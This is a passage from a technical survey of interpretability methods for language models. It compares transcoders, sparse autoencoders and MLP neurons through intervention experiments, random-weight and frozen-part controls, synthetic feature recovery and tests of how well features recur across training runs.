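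The experiment is good evidence that a few readable features can account for most of a model's behavior on a narrow task. It covers only one layer of a small model, and it doesn't show what the same features do in text without dates.

### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the approach to a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. They used the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin", to find out whether the model first identifies the state as Texas or has memorised the answer.

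1. They traced which active features raised which later ones on this prompt, and sorted them into groups with labels such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". They fixed the labels and groups before intervening.
2. They pushed one group at a time to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing "Dallas" lowered "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it give answers that weren't capitals.
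3. They repeated the tracing with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" features.
4. They went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" group and activated the "California" group. The model answered "Sacramento".

This is much stronger evidence than a shared theme, because the labels predicted a particular word. This result would be hard to explain if the "California" group didn't carry information about California. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model takes the intermediate step here, alongside a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin".

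Some effects on other features are less informative than they look. A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so the researchers choose a range of layers for the edit and don't let the MLP layers in that range respond to the change. Any effect on features inside the range therefore agrees with the traced connections automatically. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's final answer, which don't have this problem. *Circuit Tracing* explains that the researchers also keep the model's attention patterns as they were before the edit, so the experiments miss any effect that works by changing where the model attends.

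The edits can also be unnaturally strong. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues made the model give a synonym of "small" instead of an antonym, in English, French and Chinese, by setting the synonym features to six times their activation on a prompt that asked for a synonym. The switch began to work at about four times that activation. This shows that the features can produce the change, but not that they would do so at their normal strength.

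A successful edit also doesn't show that each feature is specialised. *Circuit Tracing* included in its "Michael Jordan" group a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy", and suppressing the group still had a large effect on the answer "basketball". On a single prompt, a polysemantic feature can work just as well as a specialised one, because its other meanings don't come up.

An intervention is stronger evidence for a label when it works in a context very different from the one the label came from. One feature was labelled, based on plain sums, as adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It also fires in some academic citations, where no sum is written. In one of these, the journal's volume number is 36 and the year before its founding is 1959, so the publication year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers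 ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as the labels would lead us to expect, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

Such predictions are sometimes wrong. In the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but *Circuit Tracing* reports 91.

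These examples are all selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. The examples show that some groups of features act as labelled, but not how common this is among 30 million features.

### Features for words the model has not yet written

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used many prompts and compared the chosen features with random ones. It studied ordinary transcoders in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A typical prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" only because "accountant" comes after it.

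The researchers looked for features that were active at the end of the prompt and already represented "accountant". A feature qualified if it directly raised the score of that word, or if the word appeared in five of the ten texts that activated it most. They set these features to zero on prompts that a model got right and multiplied them by five on prompts it got wrong.

Zeroing the features made "an" less likely where it was correct, and multiplying them made it much more likely. Neither had much effect where the correct word was "a". This makes sense if the model predicts "a" by default unless a specific signal favors "an". Multiplying random active features didn't improve the answers, but zeroing random ones sometimes harmed them.

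The selection rule makes it unsurprising that some of these features promote "accountant". But the rule doesn't involve "an", so the effect on that word is a real test. To check whether the features promote "an" directly, the researchers repeated the edits while holding all other features fixed. The effects became much weaker, and multiplying the features did harm as often as it helped. Most of the effect therefore passes through later features, including some that promote "a" or "an". This is good evidence that the "accountant" features take part in the model's computation as their label suggests.

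Evidence for planning over a whole line of verse is more mixed. Lindsey and colleagues injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into Claude 3.5 Haiku at the end of a poem's first line. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the next line with the injected word 70 percent of the time, and it changed the rest of the line to fit, as in "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In one example where they tried different positions, the injection worked only at the line break, where the model's own planning features were active.

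In the Qwen-3 models, the corresponding features represented sounds rather than whole words. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and those for a new rhyme by 7. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming accuracy of about 60 percent. But the words they wrote before the rhyme didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original words had. The features control the sound at the end of the line, as their labels suggest, but there is little sign that the model uses them to plan the rest of the line.

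## Tests with known answers and with random parts

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows the true features, if there are any, so researchers can't check a sparse layer against them and instead rely on scores for descriptions, probes and steering. But a high score can also come from the text, which is full of patterns that people can name, or from the method, since a layer with tens of thousands of features will contain some that fit almost any label. One remedy is to build a layer whose units are known and see how many of them a sparse layer finds. Another is to replace part of the system with random numbers and see whether the scores fall.

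### A language model with readable neurons

The researchers behind *Sparse Transformer* trained a small language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4. The model has five layers and vectors of 256 entries. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons and computes

MLP(x) = W₂ TopK(ReLU(W₁x))

with K = 8. Apart from the missing offsets, this is the formula of a TopK transcoder, but here it is the model's own layer. The output for each token is a sum of eight fixed vectors, and the researchers know which eight.

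To check that the neurons were readable, they scored 100 random neurons with a form of detection. They used GPT-4o-mini and 20 test passages per neuron, half of which activated the neuron.

| Model | Neurons per MLP layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 0.500 |
| Dense | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, predicts text as well as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, as wide as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
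| Sparse, K = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The wide dense model has just as many neurons, so most of the gain comes from sparsity. The researchers also inspected 20 randomly chosen neurons by hand and found a pattern in every one. One neuron fires on the moral of a story, as in "learned a lesson", and another fires on loud noises.

Some neurons have odder patterns, such as one that fires on the colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising. At a tenth of its peak activation, it fires on words like "it" and "that", where that description hardly fits. These neurons are much easier to interpret than ordinary ones, but they don't all represent clear concepts. The layer certainly computes with them, even when their meaning is unclear.

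Small groups of these neurons also account for particular predictions. For 15 of 16 prompts, the researchers could keep 50 or fewer neurons, set the rest to zero, and still retain at least 95 percent of the probability of the expected next word. The median number of neurons kept was 12.

### How well a transcoder recovers the neurons

The researchers then trained a transcoder and an SAE on the model's layer 2, giving each the true width of 8,192 features and the true K of 8. For every neuron, they looked for the learned vector that points most nearly in the same direction. Cosine similarity measures this, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The final score is the average over all N neurons:

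score = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(uᵢ, rⱼ)

Here uᵢ is a neuron's true vector and rⱼ is a learned one. The transcoder scored 0.709 on output vectors, and the SAE scored 0.465. Random vectors would score about 0.24, because each neuron is paired with its best match among 8,192 candidates.

This is direct evidence that a transcoder finds more of a layer's real units than an SAE does, but also that it finds them imperfectly. A similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, although the transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was only about 1 percent. The average would be the same if the transcoder had copied 62 percent of the neurons exactly and missed the rest entirely. The transcoder scored lower, at 0.564, on input vectors, which determine when a feature fires. The test also matches input and output vectors separately, so one neuron's two vectors may best match two different features.

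One might suspect that a layer built to be sparse favours the transcoder, which has the same form as the layer and could copy it with no error at all. The researchers reply that the layer suits the SAE too, since every output really is a sum of eight vectors from a fixed list. They also repeated the test with other settings, three times each:

| Setting | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, K = 8 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
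| TopK, K = 4 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, K = 16 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, K = 8 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, K = 8 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so the number of active features can vary from token to token.

The first part of the reply is weaker than it looks. Even with the right list of vectors, the SAE would have to identify which eight were added from their sum alone, which is hard because 8,192 vectors in 256 dimensions overlap a great deal. The transcoder takes the layer's input, which the layer itself uses to select its neurons. The repeated tests are more convincing, because the transcoder stays well ahead even when a different K or selection rule means it no longer has the layer's exact form.

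So the ranking of the two methods looks sound for layers of this kind. But the layer favours transcoders in another way, because it has a sparse set of units to find. An ordinary MLP layer, where hundreds of neurons act at once, may have no such set. The researchers also always used the true number of features, which nobody knows for an ordinary layer.

The Matryoshka transcoder did worst of the five. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's word-pair test, however, a Matryoshka transcoder matched eight times as many phrases as a plain one. The two tests used very different models, but if both results hold more widely, the training method that gives the most recognisable features is not the one that best recovers the units a layer computes with.

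### Compressing the known neurons

The researchers used the same model to test whether polysemantic neurons come from superposition. If they do, compressing many specialised neurons into a narrower layer should produce neurons with several meanings. The researchers trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons, with no limit on how many could be active, to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192. The dense layer's normalised error was 0.078.

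They then measured how active each dense neuron was, on average, when a given sparse neuron fired. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80 percent of this activity. Each dense neuron, in turn, drew 80 percent of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. The second figure largely follows from the first, because there are eight sparse neurons for every dense one and 8 × 20 = 160. One dense neuron combined four unrelated sparse neurons, which fired on or after the words "own", "they", "together" and "upon".

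The dense neurons' weights also reflected this mixing. For each dense neuron, the researchers averaged the vectors of the sparse neurons behind it, weighted by their influence, and compared the result with the dense neuron's vector. The cosine similarity was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the pairing.

This makes it more plausible that a dense layer can hide a larger set of specialised units. It doesn't show that the MLP layers of ordinary language models arose this way, since nobody trained those layers to imitate a sparse one. Neither of the paper's two case studies tests whether a transcoder trained on the dense layer recovers the original 8,192 neurons. That test would most closely match what transcoders are supposed to do in practice.

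Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a related test on a real layer, the MLP in layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. They trained new layers of the same dense type to imitate it and counted how many of the original layer's 10,240 neurons reappeared, requiring a cosine similarity above 0.7 on both the input and output sides. A new layer of equal width had room for every neuron, but only 72.6 percent reappeared. In a layer one-eighth as wide, which had room for 12.5 percent, only 0.9 percent reappeared, even though that layer explained 85 percent of the variance.

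Matching weights may understate what a narrow layer preserves. In a student a quarter as wide as the original, about 7 percent of the original neurons had no close match but still affected the student's output, which reflected whether they were strongly active. By the same criterion, 9 percent had both a match and a preserved effect. A low similarity score therefore shows only that no single unit provides a neuron's contribution, not that the contribution is missing.

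### Recovering synthetic features

With synthetic data, researchers can know every feature exactly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, treated them as the true features, and made each data point a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time to match the data.

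In the simplest version, all features were equally common. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them, which shows that the task was possible. The other three types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67 percent of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a learned vector with a similarity above 0.8.

In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

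With the range of frequencies the researchers chose, the most common 8 percent of features produce about 55 percent of all activations. This helps explain how a layer can reconstruct much of the data while missing most of the features. Explained variance also doesn't show whether an SAE recovered 43 percent of the features or 7 percent.

The made-up data are more crowded than a real model's activations. They have 20 features active in 100 dimensions, whereas the SAEs that the same researchers trained on Gemma-2-2B typically used 160 features in 2,304 dimensions. The made-up features also occur independently of each other, unlike concepts in text. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best, with an average similarity of 0.644 at K = 20 and 0.825 at K = 100, while the other types stayed below 0.5. So the order of the methods is fairly stable, but how much they recover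 depends heavily on the data and on K.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, where the true features are unknown. They compared each normal SAE with three versions that could learn only in part:

- With a frozen decoder, every feature keeps a random output vector.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, output vectors start at random and may move only as long as their cosine similarity to the starting vector is at least 0.8.
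- With a frozen encoder, every feature keeps a random input vector, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

If a benchmark gives higher scores for learned features, SAEs with random parts should do much worse than normal SAEs. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the best of them scored 0.87 on automated interpretability against 0.90 for normal SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with one feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing with RAVEL.

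No single version achieved all three results. These are the separate scores for BatchTopK SAEs, averaged over three runs:

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Probing, one feature | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The interpretability result is less damaging than it first appears, because the soft-frozen version's high score doesn't show that random features are easy to describe. The score depends on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen version can learn its encoder. The frozen encoder is the fairer test, and with it only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7, though that is still a lot for untrained input directions.

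The limit on the soft-frozen decoder is also looser than it sounds. The researchers calculate that the chance of an arbitrary direction lying within reach of any of the 73,728 output vectors is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a vector can have a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is closer than the SAE in the *Sparse Transformer* test came to the true neurons on average. The researchers also tried a limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 to a new direction. The causal editing score fell only to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637, so the loose limit can't fully explain the results.

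Much of the probing score seems to come from the number of features. Guessing would score 0.5. The fully trained SAE scores 0.221 above that and the frozen encoder 0.138, about three fifths as much. Among 73,728 random directions, some will separate sports articles from other news by luck.

The causal editing score averages RAVEL's causality and isolation scores, so an edit that did nothing would score 0.5. Every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama, so only the scores from layer 12 of Gemma are informative. The method also trains a mask that selects which features to change, so an edit can succeed by changing many random features together, even if none of them represents a country or a language.

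The frozen versions nearly matched the normal SAEs, which kept a small advantage. Across layers, models and types of SAE, the normal SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

### Models with random weights

A stricter control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with models at the start of training and with models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a further control, they gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, so even two occurrences of the same word got unrelated vectors.

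Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 features per SAE and was given the fuzzing test. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while scores for the fresh random vectors stayed near chance. An SAE can therefore get good interpretability scores from a network that has learned nothing about language, as long as the network always receives the same vector for the same word.

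Heap and colleagues suggest that the sparse structure is already in the text and that random layers preserve it. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz, where z lists the few active concepts and D holds a direction for each. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can still find the concepts. A real layer also applies a nonlinear function, but in small experiments random networks with a ReLU preserved the sparse structure and sometimes strengthened it. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these effects explains their results.

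However, the features in random models are simpler. The researchers used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that fires only on "dog" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight words has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way, so their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Such features can still get a full fuzzing score.

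Other studies found a clearer gap between trained and random models. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2023 that interpretability scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues found lower scores for random weights in their smallest models. In chess models, SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained weights than from random ones. Heap and colleagues think chess differs from text because a rare word already points to a concept, whereas a useful chess concept like a knight fork need not be rare in the moves. If they are right, the problem is most serious for features close to single words and less serious for features that a model has to compute.

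Ye and colleagues included a random model in their automated interpretability test. They scored its neurons but did not train an SAE or transcoder on it. On Gemma-2-2B, the random neurons scored 0.679, the trained neurons 0.710, the SAE 0.782 and the transcoder 0.790. The transcoder's lead over the random neurons was 0.111, compared with under 0.06 in probing. But the trained neurons scored only 0.031 higher than the random ones.

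### What a tie with a random baseline means

Korznikov and colleagues write that passing the standard benchmarks may be necessary for a good set of features but is not sufficient. They call their work a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. Heap and colleagues likewise don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models.

This reading is right because a tie shows that a test can't distinguish two things, not that they are equally bad. For individual features, even calling a good detection score "necessary" may be too strong, since a feature that makes sense through its effect on the output can have a poor detection score. A score of 0.9 means little without the score of a random baseline, because only the gap between them is evidence of learning.

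This criticism applies less to some of the earlier evidence. When Anthropic swapped "Texas" features for "California" ones, for example, the labels predicted a specific output word. Neither study of random baselines included such an edit.

### Controls for transcoders

The results with frozen parts, the results on synthetic features, and Heap and colleagues' results with random models all come from SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues say the frozen-part test would also work for transcoders, but they didn't run it on transcoders and don't claim the gaps would be the same size.

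Shabalin and Piotrowski came closest to such a control. They saved the random starting values of a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features for Gemma 3 4B, then compared each feature's encoder vector after training with its starting value. Features that closely matched an original neuron had typically lost their starting direction, with a median cosine similarity near zero. The rest had a median of 0.48, and many were still above 0.8. The cosine similarity between two unrelated vectors with this many dimensions is typically within about 0.02 of zero.

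A good part of this transcoder therefore resembles a soft-frozen encoder, although it wasn't trained as one. That may depend on the training method, because in a JumpReLU transcoder most of the features that still fired had moved a long way. The resemblance also doesn't show that the features that stayed put are uninterpretable. Scoring them separately from the features that moved would be an easy way to test that.

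The frozen-encoder result should carry over to transcoders fairly directly. With a random encoder, a feature fires on much the same tokens whether the decoder is trained to reproduce the input or predict the MLP's output, because only the thresholds can adapt. A transcoder also reads almost the same vector as a residual-stream SAE. A transcoder with a frozen random encoder should therefore have a similar share of features that score above 0.7, perhaps 30 percent. Skip transcoders average about 0.80 on detection, which is probably well above what random directions would score, but nobody can say by how much without running the experiment.

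## Comparison with the MLP's own neurons

Unlike a replacement layer's features, an MLP layer's own neurons need no extra training, and the model certainly computes with them. A replacement layer is therefore worth building only if its features are clearly easier to understand than the neurons, or if they isolate concepts that no single neuron isolates. A fair comparison has to account for sparsity, because a few dozen active features are easier to read than thousands of active neurons, whatever each unit represents.

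### Putting neurons and features on the same footing

The simplest adjustment is to apply TopK to the neurons, ranking their activations by size and ignoring their signs. Gated MLP layers, which most recent models use, need another adjustment. In these layers the activation of neuron i is

aᵢ = σ(gᵢ) uᵢ

where gᵢ is the dot product of the input x with the neuron's row in a "gate" matrix, and uᵢ is its dot product with the neuron's row in an "up" matrix. The function σ is a smooth relative of ReLU. When gᵢ is large and positive, σ(gᵢ) is almost equal to gᵢ, so the activation is close to the product gᵢuᵢ. The direction in which a small change to x raises this product fastest is

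uᵢ · (gate row) + gᵢ · (up row)

If gᵢ and uᵢ are about equally large, this direction is roughly up + gate when uᵢ is positive and up − gate when uᵢ is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that strong activations usually have a positive gᵢ, while uᵢ is positive about as often as negative.

Suppose the gate row is (1, 0) and the up row is (0, 1). The input (3, 3) gives an activation of about 9, and (3, −3) gives about −9. These inputs are perpendicular, so they may be unrelated, yet both activate the neuron strongly. The layer adds the neuron's output vector for the first input and subtracts it for the second. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one for each sign, so the 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B become 20,480 units. With both adjustments, the MLP layer has the form of a narrow transcoder that required no separate training.

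### Descriptions and human ratings

Ye and colleagues applied only the first adjustment, with K = 10, and put neurons through the same automated and human tests as the sparse layers. The table sets the neurons' results on Gemma-2-2B beside those of the SAE and the transcoder:

| Units | Automated score | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.710 | 6 | 8 | 36 |
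| Neurons, ten largest activations only | 0.772 | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE features | 0.782 | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder features | 0.790 | 16 | 11 | 23 |

Keeping only the neurons' ten largest activations closes more than three quarters of the gap in automated scores between neurons and transcoder features. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raises the neurons' score from 0.751 to 0.807, close to the SAE's 0.817. Much of the sparse layers' apparent advantage on this test therefore seems to come from having few active units. The test is coarse, though, and could miss a real difference.

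Out of 50 units of each kind, the rater could interpret 27 transcoder features, 18 filtered neurons and 14 unfiltered neurons. The transcoder's lead over unfiltered neurons is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over filtered neurons could be. As in the comparison with the SAE, superficial features account for most of each lead.

The comparison with unfiltered neurons may not have been fully blind. The rater correctly guessed the origin of 86 percent of the unfiltered neurons, apparently because their activations were small and varied a lot. For filtered neurons, the rater guessed correctly 28 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

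### What neurons respond to below their peak

Neither of those tests shows much about how a neuron's meaning changes with the strength of its activation. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined this on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with the sort test, in which Claude matches a text to one of two units. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the example texts came from each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the texts came from the whole activation range.

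The weaker activations might be noise or a mixture of several concepts. To find out, the researchers sorted up to 4,096 strong activations from each of 50 random neurons into 16 clusters, according to which other neurons were active at the same time. Claude Sonnet then matched excerpts to one of two clusters from the same neuron and was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It may sometimes have relied on a repeated word rather than a shared idea, but the result suggests that many neurons combine several recognisable themes, which a sparse layer could separate.

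### Tracing computations through neurons

Even polysemantic neurons could be good enough for explaining a single prediction, as a polysemantic feature was in the "Michael Jordan" case. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs for subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for such a behaviour. To test one, the researchers fixed every other neuron at its average activation and measured

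faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

Here m is the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one, and "none" means that all the neurons are set to their averages. If "are" is the correct form and m is 4 for the full model, 3.8 for the circuit, and 0 for "none", the faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also checked that removing the circuit makes the difference in scores disappear.

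About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both measures, and SAE features did not give smaller circuits. Earlier studies had found that neurons did much worse, partly because they treated the entries of the MLP layer's output vector as "neurons". Circuits built from those entries were about 100 times larger. This is expected because the nonlinearity acts on each hidden neuron separately, while nothing in the layer's design gives a single output entry its own meaning. Arora and colleagues also used a better method for estimating each neuron's influence.

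This is strong evidence that neurons can be a sparse basis for tracing a computation, but the task is narrow, with four sentence templates, and the comparison covers SAEs, not transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders on 30 prompts. They measured how much of the influence on a prediction passes through the chosen units rather than through what those units leave out. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders did better than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

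Arora and colleagues also repeated Anthropic's Dallas experiment, using the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a cross-layer transcoder. Their method selected 257 neurons for the Dallas question. From these they picked 23 with especially meaningful automated descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capitals of other states, and scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer.

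One neuron in the "say a capital" group was described as relating to the word "is" in connection with state capitals. Changing only this neuron's activation switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions about state capitals. A single neuron can therefore have a recognisable role across many prompts.

Some neurons fit their group names only loosely. One in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group is described as responding to words ending in "un". The researchers also chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, so this example doesn't show that all 257 are interpretable. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. A good replacement layer could reduce that number.

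Neuron labels can also help change a model's behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied the signs of distress, such as repeated apologies, that Gemma 3 27B shows when a user keeps rejecting its answers to impossible puzzles. They had Claude Haiku pick 41 neurons whose top texts and promoted words seemed related to emotion, then reversed and strengthened those neurons' outputs. The share of conversations with a distress rating of at least 5 out of 10 fell from 66 to 31 percent, and scores on two general benchmarks didn't change. Repeating the edit with the neurons Haiku rejected would show how much the labels contributed.

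### Transcoder features that copy a neuron

When Shabalin and Piotrowski traced the same predictions with neurons and with transcoders, the two methods often selected similar-looking units. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of the same neuron. The usual threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7 for each vector. In most of the transcoders they examined, these features form a separate cluster, so the threshold is not entirely arbitrary.

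They counted neuron features in 13 published transcoders. The table shows some of the results for a layer two thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6:

| Model and number of features | Share of all features | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, 262,000 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, 262,000 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, 262,000 | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B, 164,000 | 8.0% | 56.1% |
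| Llama 3.1 8B, 131,000 | 16.2% | 59.2% |

The two shares differ because neuron features fire, on average, more than ten times as often as other features. In a transcoder with 1,000 features, for example, 90 might copy neurons and fire on 2 percent of tokens each, while the other 910 fire on 0.1 percent each. A token would then activate an average of 1.8 neuron features and 0.9 other features, so 9 percent of the features would account for about two thirds of the activations.

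The shares are lower with a stricter threshold and when more layers are included. With a threshold of 0.7, neuron features account for more than half of the activations, on average over the second half of the model, in seven of the 13 transcoders. In one transcoder for Qwen 3 1.7B, they account for only 14 percent. Neuron features are usually less common in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, for instance, they account for 22 percent of activations in the first half of the model and 53 percent in the second.

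In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fires about a third as often as its neuron does when researchers keep only the 32 strongest neurons on each token. So the feature mostly picks out part of the neuron's activity rather than copying it exactly. This fits the sort test, in which neurons are as readable as features at their strongest activations but less readable at weaker ones. For these features, a transcoder may improve readability mainly by applying a stricter threshold to neurons the model already had.

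### Training again from a different seed

If a feature is a real part of the layer's computation, it should reappear when training is repeated with a different random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by pairing the features of two SAEs that differed only in their seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

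When SAEs with 131,000 features were trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared across training runs. The figure was 42 percent for a smaller SAE on Pythia-160M, and after nine runs about 35 percent of features had still appeared in just one. TopK SAEs were less stable than ReLU SAEs.

Features found in both runs had better automated descriptions on average, but many found in only one run were readable too. One such feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on detection. The most similar feature in the other run responded to single characters inside longer words. A readable feature can be an accident of one training run, or a real pattern that the other run missed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs are a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features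 a model uses.

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a similar test on TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with K = 64. The last two columns follow from their published counts:

| Number of features | Features that recur | Of these, neuron features | Share of neuron features that recur | Share of other features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 94% | 9% |
| 131,072 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 94% | 5% |
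| 262,144 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 89% | 3% |
| 1,048,576 | 22,000 | 10,500 | 91% | 1% |

Nearly all neuron features recur, but hardly any of the others do. Making the transcoder 32 times as wide only roughly doubles the number of recurring features, to 22,000. That is close to the 20,480 units produced by splitting the original neurons by sign. If recurrence is the test of reliability, few of the features that a wider TopK transcoder adds are reliable.

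In a JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features on the same layer, by contrast, about 67,000 features recur and only 13,000 are neuron features. Even if every neuron feature recurs, at least 54,000 recurring features match no single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski list these features as unexplained. Their statement that neuron features are most of what transcoders reliably learn therefore applies to the TopK transcoders they trained, but not to this one.

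A feature that fails to recur also may not be noise. For example, one training run might learn three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, while another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. The features within each set are perpendicular to one another, and both sets span the same space. But no feature in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so a threshold of 0.7 would classify all of them as unstable.

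Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found something similar in 96 TopK SAEs trained on a middle layer of GPT-2. The features that almost never recurred in other training runs still spanned similar subspaces each time. However, removing these unstable features hurt the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, although the researchers removed four times as many to allow for how rarely they fire. The unstable features also responded more often to surface patterns, and 39 percent of their descriptions mentioned substrings, compared with 11 percent for stable features.

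These were SAEs on the residual stream, so transcoders may behave differently. If the result carries over, some unmatched features would belong to a real region of the model's activations, but the choice of individual features within that region would be arbitrary. A label for one such feature would not describe a separate unit in the original layer.

### Responses to small changes in the input

The Jacobian provides a more direct comparison between a transcoder and the layer it imitates, since it describes how a layer's output responds to small changes in its input. Each active transcoder feature contributes the matrix deᵀ to it, where d is the feature's decoder vector and e its encoder vector. Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity between two such matrices, A for the original layer and B for the replacement, treated as long lists of numbers:

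alignment = Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

In the toy transcoder, feature A writes twice the first input entry to the second output entry, and feature B copies the second input entry to the first output entry. Suppose the original layer does only what feature A does. Feature A alone then has an alignment of 1 with the layer, feature B alone has 0, and the two together have 0.89, so adding feature B makes the match worse.

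Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this for a Gemma Scope transcoder on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. All the active features together had an alignment of about 0.3. The neuron features alone had about the same alignment, while the other features alone had only about 0.05. The pattern was similar in late layers of the other Gemma 3 transcoders they tested, except in the last few layers. In those late layers, when as many of the original neurons were active as transcoder features, the neurons' alignment was 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the whole transcoder's.

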